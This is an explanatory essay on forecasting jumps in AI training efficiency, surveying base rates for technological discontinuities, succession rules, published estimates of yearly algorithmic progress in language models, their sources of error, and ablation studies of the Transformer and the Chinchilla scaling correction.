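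For a yearly rate, he measured how long each technology took to have its first big discontinuity, counting from 1750 or from the technology's beginning if that was later. Leaving out printing, the eleven waits averaged 88 years, which gives a rate of about 1% a year for a technology that has a discontinuity at some point. Multiplying this by the 10% gives 0.1% a year for any given technology, the same as AI Impacts' average. The 88-year average doesn't apply to technologies in general, because it excludes those that haven't yet had a big discontinuity. If the 38 technologies without one had existed for 150 years each, there would be eleven big discontinuities in a combined total of about 6,700 years, or 0.16% a year.

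A researcher at AI Impacts replied that the two studies covered different stages of selection. Sempere had estimated that 24% of technologies look like strong candidates, whereas AI Impacts had started from strong candidates and confirmed 32% of them. Multiplying the two gives about 8%, which agrees with Sempere's 4 in 50. Of the eight technologies that appeared in both studies, Sempere had rated seven as plausibly big discontinuities, and AI Impacts had confirmed three.

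However, the reply added that some of Sempere's entries were whole fields, such as robotics, while others were as narrow as condoms. A broad field contains many technologies, so it may well have a discontinuity somewhere even if each technology rarely has one. For example, if ten independent technologies each have a 5% chance of a discontinuity, the chance of at least one is 40%. Sempere checked his list and found big discontinuities in 24% of both the broad entries (five of 21) and the narrow ones (seven of 29), but these are too few cases to rule out a substantial difference.

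Sempere thought it plausible to treat AI as a broad field, but noted that many of its discontinuities might not matter. The compute needed to reach a fixed loss is a single metric, so a forecast about it should start from the lower rate for narrow technologies. A forecast about a sudden advance anywhere in AI would justify a higher rate. Sempere raised his estimate for AI to a 30% chance of a large robust discontinuity, at perhaps 2% a year if there is one, but said he had no principled method for the adjustment.

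### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

Mathematical conjectures provide a different kind of base rate. Like many problems in machine learning, they are theoretical, and we usually know when each one was posed and solved. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal used a list that AI Impacts compiled from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated in 2020. Averaging only the solved conjectures would underestimate how long solutions take, because the hardest problems are still open. Bergal therefore used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which counts each open conjecture as unsolved for as long as people have been able to work on it. The share still unsolved fell roughly exponentially, halving every 117 years, which corresponds to a constant hazard rate of ln 2 / 117, or about 0.6% a year.

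Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, also used Wikipedia and found 144 conjectures with usable dates, of which 60 had been solved. Their best estimate was that an open conjecture has a 1% chance of being solved each year, for an average wait of 100 years. Bergal's half-life of 117 years implies an average wait of 169 years if the hazard rate is constant, so the two estimates differ more than they seem to. Hisano and Sornette had too little data to tell an exponential distribution from several other shapes, and they concluded that growth in the number of mathematicians largely hides the true distribution. Both lists also leave out many conjectures that were solved within a few years, before they could become famous.

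Hisano and Sornette applied their estimate to the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly can also be solved quickly. An earlier estimate, based on 18 solved problems and no open ones, had given about a 50% chance of an answer by 2024. Hisano and Sornette got 41%. They say they allowed for the growing number of mathematicians, but a constant 1% chance a year also gives 41% over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem. By 2012, the first 41 of those years had already passed without an answer. At a constant 1% a year, the chance of an answer in the remaining twelve years was only 11%, and 2024 passed without one.

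These rates apply to a single named problem, but many different ideas could produce an efficiency gain. Hazard rates for independent problems add up. If there were fifty open problems, each with a 0.6% chance per year of being solved and each worth a tenfold gain, the combined rate would be 0.3 a year, and somebody would solve at least one in about a quarter of years. Nobody knows how many such problems there are, so the conjecture data are little help in estimating the rate for the whole field.

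### Turning counts into a probability

The simplest estimate of the hazard rate h is the number of jumps divided by the years of observation. The chance of at least one jump in t years is then 1 − e^(−h·t). Over ten years, a rate of 0.1% a year gives a 1% chance, the conjecture rate of 0.6% gives 6%, and a rate of 1% gives 9.5%.

This calculation assumes that jumps arrive independently at a steady rate. AI Impacts' counts allow a rough check. If every trend had the same chance, an average of 0.37 large robust discontinuities per trend would leave 69% of trends with none and 5% with two or more. The actual figures are 68% and 5%. Some of this agreement must be luck, since the trends have different lengths and some share the same events. The assumption fits much less well for all discontinuities of more than ten years. With an average of 2.3 per trend, only 10% of trends should have had none,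 but 47% had none. These discontinuities are concentrated in certain trends, so a trend that has had one is more likely to have another. Grace also found that sharp changes in the rate of progress usually coincided with a discontinuity, so a jump may be the start of a faster trend.

Dividing the number of jumps by the number of years works poorly when the record is short. Five years without a jump would give a rate of zero, which is implausible. The traditional remedy is Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of success on the next trial as (S + 1)/(T + 2) after S successes in T trials. For events in continuous time, the estimate depends on how long a trial is. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives the example of a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. The chance of an earthquake in the next decade is 33% if a trial is a decade and 48%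 if a trial is a year.

Sevilla and Erdil instead treat the rate as unknown and begin with a distribution over possible rates that does not depend on the unit of time. After S jumps in T years, their recommended chance of no jump in the next t years is

(1 + t/T)^(−(S + 1))

If the forecaster starts the record at the first known jump, the exponent is −S, because a record that starts with a jump is bound to contain one. With no jumps in five years, the formula gives a 17% chance of one in the next year. That is far below the true 38% in field B, but much better than an estimate of zero.

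After ten years without a jump, the chance for the next year falls to 9%. If the rate were known, a quiet spell would make no difference. Suppose a field's hazard rate is either 0.5 or 0.05 a year and a forecaster considers both equally likely. She begins with a 22% chance of a jump in the next year. Five quiet years are much more likely at the lower rate, so after seeing them she gives the higher rate only about a 10% chance, and her forecast for the next year drops to 8% even though the field has not changed. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that uncertainty about the rate can produce this pattern even when the hazard rate is rising.

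The formula adds one imaginary jump to the record, which can make its probabilities too high when there is little data. For example, Chile had three earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more between 2010 and 2015. As of 2022, Sevilla and Erdil put the chance of another by 2030 at 62% without the imaginary event and 77% with their recommended formula. They warn against relying on the formula when the record is short and there are other reasons to expect a long wait.

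### Lindy's rule and the successor to the Transformer

The Lindy effect is the tendency of things that have lasted a long time to last a long time more. Cook (2012), in *The Lindy effect*, contrasts technologies with people and atoms. A person's chance of dying rises with age and an atom's chance of decaying stays constant, but a technology's chance of disappearing falls as it gets older. People who know only how long something has lasted can use this pattern to forecast how much longer it will last.

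Scott Alexander applied the rule to AI in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), which answers people who think human-level AI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. The Transformer and the large language models built on it were nine years old, so he expected a discovery of the same importance in about nine more years, with a 25% chance of one within three. For a discovery as important as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, he expected a wait of sixteen years, with a 25% chance of one within about five.

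The rule follows from an assumption about timing. Suppose today is equally likely to be any moment between the Transformer and its successor. If the successor arrives within three years, the nine years so far make up at least three quarters of the whole interval, so today must fall in the last quarter. The chance of that is 25%. In general, after a years without a successor, the chance of one within t more years is

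t / (a + t)

This is Sevilla and Erdil's formula for a record that begins with one jump and contains no others. It gives a 10% chance of another jump within one year, 25% within three, 50% within nine and 75% within 27. The average wait is infinite, so "about as long again" can only refer to the median. A constant hazard rate with the same nine-year median would give 21% within three years and 88% within 27. Alexander thinks the next paradigm will probably arrive sooner than the rule predicts, partly because there are now far more AI researchers.

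The answer depends heavily on which discovery starts the clock:

| Most recent landmark | Years since, in 2026 | Chance of a successor within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network (1967) | 59 | 5% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 16% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 25% |
| Chatbots trained with human feedback (2022) | 4 | 43% |
| Models that reason at length before answering (2024) | 2 | 60% |

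All five dates come from Alexander's own list, made in hindsight, of the main steps towards today's language models. Each row's estimate is for a different event, a discovery as important as that row's landmark. The rule can't determine which discoveries are equally important. Someone who thought AlexNet was the right comparison would start in 2012 and get 18%.

Even with the whole list, the estimate depends on the starting date. If the record starts in 1967 and all five landmarks count equally, Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives a 22% chance of another within three years. If it starts in 2010, with four landmarks, the chance is 50%. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* recommends choosing several plausible starting dates and averaging the results, which gives 36% for these two. The average is less arbitrary than either figure, but someone still has to decide which dates are plausible.

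The rule also performs badly just after a landmark. In 2018, one year after the Transformer, it would have given a 75% chance of an equally important successor by 2021, but none appears on Alexander's list. People are most likely to ask about the next breakthrough soon after the last one, so the moment they ask is not a random point in the interval between the two.

Alexander defends Lindy's rule only as a default. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, also from May 2026, he recommends it for "conditions of true ignorance" and says it is better to understand the process behind a trend. His example is a geyser with a sign giving the time of its last eruption. If it erupted ten minutes ago, the rule gives an 86% chance of another eruption within the hour, and if it last erupted 100,000 years ago, the chance is about one in 900 million. These are sensible guesses for someone who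 knows nothing else about geysers, but a geologist with a record of earlier eruptions should ignore the rule. The 25% for the Transformer's successor likewise reflects how little the forecaster knows about how often large efficiency gains occur, and she should change it readily when she has evidence.

### Errors in choosing and counting cases

Hindsight affects which cases people remember, so lists of landmarks rarely include ideas that looked as promising at the time as the successful ones but led nowhere. To reduce this bias, a forecaster can use a list made for another purpose, as Sempere did, and decide what counts as a jump before looking at the data.

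Another common error is to count famous inventions without checking whether they caused a jump in any metric. Penicillin caused no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis. Those deaths fell fastest slightly before doctors could have been using it widely, and the earlier treatment also worked, although it was terrible to take. After the printing press, the doubling time of book production in western Europe fell from 104 years to 43, but AI Impacts found no robust discontinuity. Alexander's landmarks have the same problem when used to set a base rate for efficiency jumps. Training chatbots with human feedback made language models far more useful, but that doesn't mean it reduced the compute needed to reach a given loss.

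Sudden spending can also look like a technical breakthrough. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship that Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and was around 400 years ahead of a steady trend. It lost money for years, and Grace could find little reason for its size except that Brunel thought it was a good idea. In 2020, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had ten times as many parameters as the largest model of a few months earlier. Much of its improvement came from using more compute along a known scaling law, so anyone who inferred algorithmic progress from a graph of capability over time would overestimate it. Measuring the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability avoids this error. However, a surge in research spending can still produce a real efficiency gain, much as the Manhattan Project produced a real increase in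 explosive power. A base rate that includes such cases applies only if similar surges are about as likely in the forecast period as they were in the past.

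## Measuring the yearly gain in machine learning efficiency

A tenfold efficiency gain would stand out in a field that normally improves 1.5× a year, but would be an ordinary year's progress in one that improves 10× a year. Published estimates for language models span more than that range. Researchers have used two main methods. One is to pick a level of capability and track over time the least compute anyone has needed to reach it. The other is to fit a statistical model in which capability depends on compute and the date, and to treat the effect of the date as the efficiency gain. Most of the resulting figures are for software progress.

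### Following the least compute

Suppose one developer reaches a given level of capability with 10²⁵ FLOP, and two years later another reaches it with 10²⁴. The compute needed fell tenfold in two years, which is √10, or 3.2×, a year. In general, if the earlier model used C₁ and a later one used C₂, t years apart,

yearly gain = (C₁/C₂)^(1/t)

The formula gives absurd results when t is small. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. The formula converts this into a yearly efficiency gain of 5¹², or about 244 million times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives this pair as a warning. The gap more likely arose because xAI used an unusually large amount of compute for the result it got than because algorithms improved fivefold in a month.

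Errors in the compute figures grow in the same way. If each of the two figures is off by a factor of two, their ratio can be off by a factor of four. When the figures are two years apart, this changes the yearly gain by a factor of two, so the 3.2× could be 1.6× or 6.3×. When they are one month apart, it changes the yearly gain by a factor of 4¹², or about 17 million.

Analysts therefore use more than two models where they can. They list every model that reached the chosen level, keep those that used less compute than any before them, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of compute against release date. Hernandez and Brown used an early version of this method on image classifiers. They had the important advantage of retraining the models themselves, so they knew how much compute each one needed. They found a 44× efficiency gain between 2012 and 2019, which is about 1.7× a year, or a doubling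 roughly every 16 months. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) still uses this as its historical rate.

For recent language models, analysts have to rely on outside estimates of compute. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) combined Epoch AI's compute estimates for models from 2023 to 2025 with their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. Scher fitted a separate line at every fifth point on the index, and the resulting yearly gains ranged from 2× at 50 points to about 30,000× at 45 points. The median was 16×. A weighted geometric mean, with more weight on the levels Scher trusted more, was 57×, which the title rounds to 60×.

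The median is the safer of those two figures, because much of the difference between them comes from the 45-point level. Without that level, Scher's weighted average falls to about 25×. The level's trend line begins with xAI's Grok 3, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with an estimated tenth of the compute. Dropping Grok 3 still leaves a slope of about 3,000× a year, so that model is not the only cause of the steep slope.

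In the comments under the essay, a critic argued that the result was largely due to Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. Scher recalculated without them and got a weighted average of 44× and the same median of 16×. The critic withdrew that claim but still thought such scattered slopes showed the method was unreliable. Scher predicted that the least compute needed to score 65 on the index would fall 20× in the year to September 2026, and the critic predicted a fall of about 13×.

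Scher's estimate is for catch-up, meaning how quickly other developers can match an existing model with less compute. These developers know the target is reachable, can often copy the methods, and can train on the first model's outputs. Frontier progress is the improvement that leading developers get from better methods at a given amount of compute. It is harder to measure because it depends on what the old methods would have achieved with far more compute than anyone used on them. A forecast about new methods should be compared with the frontier trend where possible, since some of the catch-up rate comes from copying.

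### Fitting capability to compute and time

Tracking the least compute needed to reach a set level of performance uses only the record-setting models and discards most of the data. A statistical model can use all of the data. In Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted one to data from about a hundred image models. They found that better algorithms had contributed as much as doubling compute every nine months, or 2.5× a year.

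Ho and colleagues did the same for language in 2024, using 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law in which loss falls as a model gets more parameters, N, and more training tokens, D:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Ho and colleagues left the floor, E, out of most versions they tried because they could not estimate it reliably from the data. They assumed that progress multiplies the effective values of N and D by a constant factor each year, so a newer model performs like an older one with more parameters and more data. Since compute is roughly 6ND, the yearly gain in efficiency is the product of the two factors. If the factors were 1.5 for parameters and 1.8 for data, efficiency would rise 2.7× a year. They found a gain of about this size, with the compute needed for a given performance halving every 8.4 months. Later work usually rounds the 2.7× to 3×.

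The researchers tried around 90 versions of the model and chose one that accounted for about 91% of the variation in results it had not been fitted to. But a model can predict loss well and still attribute too much of the improvement to compute or to time, because compute rose over time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the training compute of the largest models has grown about 5× a year. If every model lay exactly on that trend, the two effects would be indistinguishable, so the estimate depends on the models that used more or less compute than was usual for their year.

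The 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues tries to get around this. Because benchmarks tend to become too easy within a year or two, it first combines 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. The paper then assumes that

capability = k · ln(compute) + b

where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the training recipe, including the data. Meta trained its Llama models in several sizes with the same recipe, so comparing sizes within a generation gives k without any change in methods. The average k over three generations was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer who wanted that much extra capability from compute alone would have had to multiply it by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

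This estimate of k comes from twelve models. The yearly gain is 4× with k from Llama 2 and 20× with k from Llama 3.1, a difference Ho and colleagues could not explain. They also estimated k from every model with a compute figure, which gave 2.7× a year. Later models had both more compute and better recipes, so this estimate attributes some of the gain from better recipes to compute. A plain regression on compute and date gave 20×. The same dataset therefore supports anything from 2.7× to 20× a year, depending on how the analyst separates the effect of compute from that of time.

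Another approach starts from the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, found that within a family of models the horizon rises roughly as compute to the power 0.45. Solving for the efficiency gain gives

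yearly gain = H^(1/0.45) / G

where H is the yearly growth in the time horizon and G the yearly growth in training compute. For example, a horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3× a year, which would take about 14× more compute each year if methods stood still. If compute actually grew 4×, better methods and data must have supplied the other 3.5×. If it grew 5×, they supplied 2.8×.

Whitfill and colleagues' own estimate was 3.5× a year, including gains from post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant or a system that reasons at length. The exponent comes from only two model families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and they inferred Qwen's time horizons from other benchmarks.

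### The estimates together

The table converts halving and doubling times to yearly gains. The intervals are 95% unless marked otherwise.

| Study | Evidence | Yearly gain | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Retrained image classifiers | 1.7× | None |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image models | 2.5× | 1.4–8× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language models, before post-training | 2.7× | 1.8–5.3× |
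| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmarks | 6× | 1–50× across three families |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | METR time horizons | 3.5× | 2–37× |
| Scher, 2025 | Catch-up on a benchmark index | 16× or 60× | 2–200× (80%) around a best guess of 20× |

The interval for the 2024 study is probably too narrow. Anson Ho, one of the study's lead authors, later reported an interval of 1.5× to 64× from updated data.

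Ho reviewed this evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. His best guess was that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 10 each year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He reached this estimate by judgement and wrote that it might change from one day to the next. He was more confident that the yearly gain is at least several-fold, because different methods had all produced rates of that size. Comparisons of individual models also support a gain of this size. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with about the same training compute, and Ho estimated the implied gain at 2–5× a year.

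The step from 3× to 10× depends heavily on post-training, for which there is little public data. A 3× yearly gain before post-training and another 3× from post-training would multiply to 9×. Anthropic has published a 3× figure for post-training, but only as an informal estimate with no supporting reasoning. Ho also gives a reason to doubt his own figure. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at 10× a year the newer model should be around a million times more efficient, yet the two designs do not look that different. He thinks better data, and improvements that help more at larger scale, may explain the gap.

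Controlled experiments give lower rates than the surveys of released models. Epoch AI calculates a rate of 2.23× a year for training runs of 10²³ FLOP from the results of Gundlach and colleagues, but their experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the rest is extrapolation. Patel and Han found a joint gain of 1.57× a year from data and recipes, and their results imply about 1.2× a year from newer recipes alone. These experiments used small models and left out post-training, so they probably understate total progress at the frontier. They are still a reason to assume a trend much slower than 10× a year when forecasting new algorithms specifically.

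No later study has narrowed the range much. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, which lists the organisation's work on the subject, has no newer estimate of the overall yearly rate than Ho's. Tadepalli, writing in October 2026, took the rate from existing studies rather than measuring it again. *The Closing Window* (2026), an August paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, quotes a range of 3× to 60×. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that three sources agree on halving times of six to eight months. They agree less than they seem to, because the 2024 paper covers only the initial stage of training, Dario Amodei's figure of about 4× a year is an insider's guess, and the third source, a study of prices, concerns the cost of running models.

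Falling prices for using AI models don't directly measure training efficiency, because the price of an answer also depends on hardware, competition, the size of the model and the number of tokens it produces. A developer can also train a small model for longer to make it cheap to run, which doesn't make training more efficient. Scher found that the price per token for a given score fell about 82× a year on a weighted average, but preferred the estimate in *Price of Progress*, by Gundlach and colleagues. *Price of Progress* counted the tokens each model used and found that prices fell 5–10× a year. After allowing for cheaper hardware and competition, it put the efficiency gain at about 3× a year, which is still only indirect evidence about training.

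### Sources of error

Leading companies often don't disclose how much compute they used, so outsiders have to estimate it. The least-compute method is especially sensitive to mistakes in these estimates because it selects the models with the lowest figures. If ten equally efficient models all used 10²⁴ FLOP, and the estimates are typically off by a factor of two, the lowest estimate will usually be about a third of the true amount, and the analyst will record a threefold gain that never happened. This error grows as developers release more models. An early version of Scher's analysis gave around 200× a year because of a few wrong entries in the database.

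The dataset also lacks a good compute figure for OpenAI's o1, which probably reached Grok 3's level first and may have used less compute. If o1 did use less, including it would make the line at that level start lower and fall less steeply.

Labs also differ in skill, and they choose how much compute and data to use with their own methods in mind. The 2024 model treats every lab as equally good in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how this can distort the result. For example, a skilled lab might reach a certain loss with a modest dataset, while a weaker lab needs ten times as much data to match it. An analyst who cannot observe skill sees the same loss from very different amounts of data and concludes that data makes little difference. Because loss has fallen over the years as datasets grew, the analyst then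 attributes most of that fall to better methods and overestimates progress. If the most skilled labs are instead the ones with the most data, the analyst mistakes the effect of skill for an effect of data and underestimates progress.

Whitfill offers one piece of evidence that the estimate is too high. In experiments that hold the methods fixed, the exponent β on data is about 0.37, but the 2024 study's fitted value is about 0.04. The yearly growth in the logarithm of effective data equals the fitted effect of time divided by β, so a β nine times too small would make the estimated growth nine times too large. If the whole 3× a year were overstated by that much, the true gain would be 3^(1/9), or about 1.13× a year.

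That is close to no progress, and Ho has called the argument potentially devastating for his own paper. But Whitfill presents the factor of nine as a first pass, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the size of the models in their dataset. The direction of the bias is also unknown. Whitfill simulated data with a true growth rate of 45% a year. The usual method gave an estimate of 93% a year when skill and data had a correlation of −0.5, and 16.5% when the correlation was +0.5. These estimates depend on how much Whitfill assumed skill varies between labs.

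Comparing models within one family, as the 2025 paper does to find k, removes part of this problem because the training recipe stays the same. Experiments in which researchers set the compute and the method remove more of it. The low rates found in experiments make the surveys' agreement less reassuring, since most surveys of released models share the weakness Whitfill describes.

When leading models all score near 100% on a benchmark, analysts can no longer use it to tell them apart, so measuring progress over many years requires combining several benchmarks. Developers may also train models to do well on popular benchmarks. To check for this, the 2025 paper compared benchmarks that leading labs report with ones they don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, compared with normal progress of 0.55 units a year, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

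Distilled models look too efficient when analysts ignore the compute used for the larger model they learned from, but excluding them is difficult because companies seldom say which models they distilled. Excluding the known distilled models made little difference in the 2025 paper, which found an efficiency gain of 6× a year without them and 5× with them. Scher thinks distilled models belong in a measure of catch-up, since followers can learn from existing models.

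Missing post-training data can bias an estimate in either direction. A study that covers only pretraining misses any later gains. But if it uses the finished model's scores and counts only pretraining compute, it overstates the model's efficiency. If post-training used as much compute as pretraining, the apparent gain is twice the real one. Scher believes post-training added less than 10% to the compute used for most models in the dataset, but Grok 4 is an exception.

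Models that reason at length also use more compute each time they answer. One of Scher's checks compares two Qwen models released 7.5 months apart. The newer one did better with about a tenth of the training compute, a gain in training efficiency of roughly 40× a year. But it produced so many more tokens that it cost more to run, which offset part of the saving in training.

### How large a jump would have to be

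Errors in the compute estimates alone mean that only a fairly large jump in efficiency would stand out from the trend. If estimates are typically off by a factor of two, the ratio between two models is typically off by a factor of 2^√2, or about 2.7. A new model would then have to beat the trend by about 7× for the gap to exceed two standard deviations. If estimates are typically off by a factor of three, that threshold rises to about 22×.

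Averaging over four models before the discovery and four after it lowers the threshold for detecting a jump from 7× to 2.7×, but the later models take time to appear. If they take a year, ordinary progress over that year could have been anywhere from 2× to 50× on Ho's interval, which is too wide a range to detect an extra 2.7×. A statistical model that assumes a constant yearly rate, as the 2024 one does, would spread even a large jump over the whole period.

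Capability scores don't need compute figures, but they are not sensitive enough to show small jumps. With k at 0.168, a 2× efficiency gain adds 0.12 units of capability at the same compute, which is less than the spread of about 0.2 units among the ten best models in the 2025 paper. A 10× gain adds 0.39 units, equivalent to about eight months of normal progress at the frontier. If a developer used the gain to reach the same capability with less compute, the scores would not show it.

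Ho and colleagues also tested how soon their scale could detect a lasting change in the rate of progress. In simulated data with moderate noise, they could detect a doubling within two or three months. But the test also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations where the rate had not changed. When they applied the test to the real scores, they found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.95 around April 2024, just short of their threshold of two.

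A large efficiency gain can leave the overall trend in capability almost unchanged. Ho's review estimates that the early reasoning models of late 2024 brought an efficiency gain of roughly 10× on tests of science and mathematics. Yet extending the trend in overall capability from September 2024 would have only slightly underestimated the following year's best models. A forecaster who wants to know whether a tenfold jump has happened would therefore learn more from an experiment that runs the old and new methods at several known amounts of compute than from the overall trend.

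## Finding how much of the gain came from a few large changes

A yearly rate is an average, so it would be the same whether researchers had made hundreds of small improvements or two very large ones. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which happened in language models between 2012 and 2023. Ho and colleagues' estimates imply a total efficiency gain of about 22,000× for roughly that period. Gundlach and colleagues account for 3,360× through experiments and extrapolation. The move from the LSTM to the Transformer contributes almost three quarters of that on a logarithmic scale.

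### Removing one improvement at a time

An ablation experiment removes one component from a working system, or swaps it for an older one, to see how much worse the system gets. Gundlach and colleagues did this to a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. After each swap, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every version could reach.

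| Newer component | Efficiency gain over the older one |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers that enter each block of the network, not those that leave it | 1.87× |
| AdamW, which sets a separate step size for each parameter, in place of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word order in place of sinusoidal | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU in place of GeLU as the nonlinear function inside each layer | 1.17× |
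| A different schedule for shrinking the steps during training | Under 1.05× |

The researchers undid four of these changes at once to get a "Retro" Transformer, close to the original 2017 design. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient, but they measured only 1.33×. The whole path from LSTM to modern Transformer shows the same kind of shortfall, from 21.7× to 7.9×. They compare the problem to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would perform worse there than it did in a Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

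Even these small figures are uncertain. The 1.33× comes from lines fitted through many training runs. Comparing individual runs instead gives 2.7× for the same change, and lowers the 7.9× to 5.9×.

Gundlach and colleagues then added rough figures from other papers for improvements that are hard to test at this size: 2× for mixture of experts, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks but uses only a few for each token, so it can have more parameters without a matching increase in compute. These additions bring the total to about 76×, which is still about 290 times smaller than the 22,000× to be explained.

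### Two lines with different slopes

The missing factor could come from improvements that help more at larger scale. To check, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs, Retro Transformers and modern Transformers on the same web text, at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. For each design, they took the best loss at each amount of compute, subtracted an assumed floor of 1.9 and fitted a power law. The Retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's 0.093 and well above the LSTM's 0.067.

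On a chart of excess loss against training compute, with both axes logarithmic, each design appears as a line sloping down to the right. The horizontal distance between two lines is the efficiency gain, because it represents the ratio of the compute the two designs need to reach the same loss. If the lines are parallel, as they nearly are for the two Transformers, the gain is scale-invariant, meaning it is the same at every level of compute. If the newer design's line is steeper, the gain keeps growing as compute increases.

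In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho reports that the efficiency gap between the LSTM and the modern Transformer grows with compute, from 6.3× at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26× at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

The Chinchilla correction also depends on scale, but in a less regular way. It is named after the model with which DeepMind corrected Kaplan and colleagues' advice in 2022. Gundlach and colleagues did no training runs for this part. They assumed that DeepMind's formula for the loss is right,

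loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

and calculated how much compute a developer wastes by following the older advice, which sets N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ · C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10⁴ · C^0.27.

With 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the older advice gives a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens. The formula's own optimum is about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. The predicted losses are 2.22 and 2.12. That looks like a small difference, but a developer with the better balance could reach 2.22 with 3.7 times less compute. Working through the same formula at other scales gives:

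| Training compute | Gain from the Chinchilla correction |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.0× |
| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 3.7× |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 18× |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 130× |

At 10¹⁹ FLOP the mistake wasted no compute. The 130× figure is hypothetical, since no developer now follows the old advice with 10²⁶ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues also caution that they don't know how many developers ever followed it.

### Adding up to 3,360×

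The reconstruction uses 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the level that the long-run trend in notable models had reached by 2023. At that scale the gains are as follows, with the logarithms and the individual shares worked out from the published factors:

| Change | Gain | Base-10 logarithm | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with the old balance of size and data | 352× | 2.55 | 72% |
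| Chinchilla correction | 3.7× | 0.57 | 16% |
| All scale-invariant changes together | 2.6× | 0.42 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 3.53 | 100% |

The first two changes make up 88% of the total. The 2.6× consists of 2× from mixture of experts and about 1.3× from the tested refinements to the Transformer, which took many researchers years of work. By this measure, progress in language models has been much more concentrated in a few large changes than progress in image classifiers, where GoogLeNet, the largest single step in Hernandez and Brown's series, made up 39%.

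Ho and colleagues had used their statistical model to estimate the importance of the same two changes. They found the Transformer equivalent to almost two years of ordinary algorithmic progress, and the Chinchilla correction to between 8 and 16 months. If the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, those are gains of about 7× and 2–4×. The two studies' estimates for Chinchilla agree, but the other study's estimate for the Transformer is 352×. Part of the reason for the difference is that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, which a single figure in years of progress cannot represent.

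The 3,360× total is also less certain than the shares. In their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Gundlach and colleagues gave a total of 6,930× and attributed close to 90% of the log gains to scale-dependent changes. The paper's current text halves the total but barely changes the share. The figure they compare the total with is imprecise too. A halving every eight months for eleven years would come to about 93,000×, so the unexplained remainder could be nearer 28× than the 6.5× they report.

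### How one discovery becomes a yearly trend

A single discovery can look like steady progress if its advantage grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the compute used to train notable models grew about 4.1× a year, and that a modern Transformer's advantage over an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year as a result. If developers had improved nothing after the Transformer and only trained larger ones, an advantage of 20× in the first year would become 33×, 53×, 87×, 141× and 230× over the next five. These figures form a straight line on a logarithmic chart, as they would if the field had made discoveries at a steady rate.

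Steven Byrnes makes this argument against the 2024 estimate in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. A commenter objected that the data behind the estimate include many models from different years with similar compute, so a statistical model should show no progress if the later ones were no better. That would be right if compute and date varied independently, but the largest models are mostly recent, and a formula with the same exponents for LSTMs and Transformers can't represent the Transformer's steeper line. Some of the benefit of greater scale will therefore be attributed to a later date. Nobody has shown how much of the measured trend arises this way.

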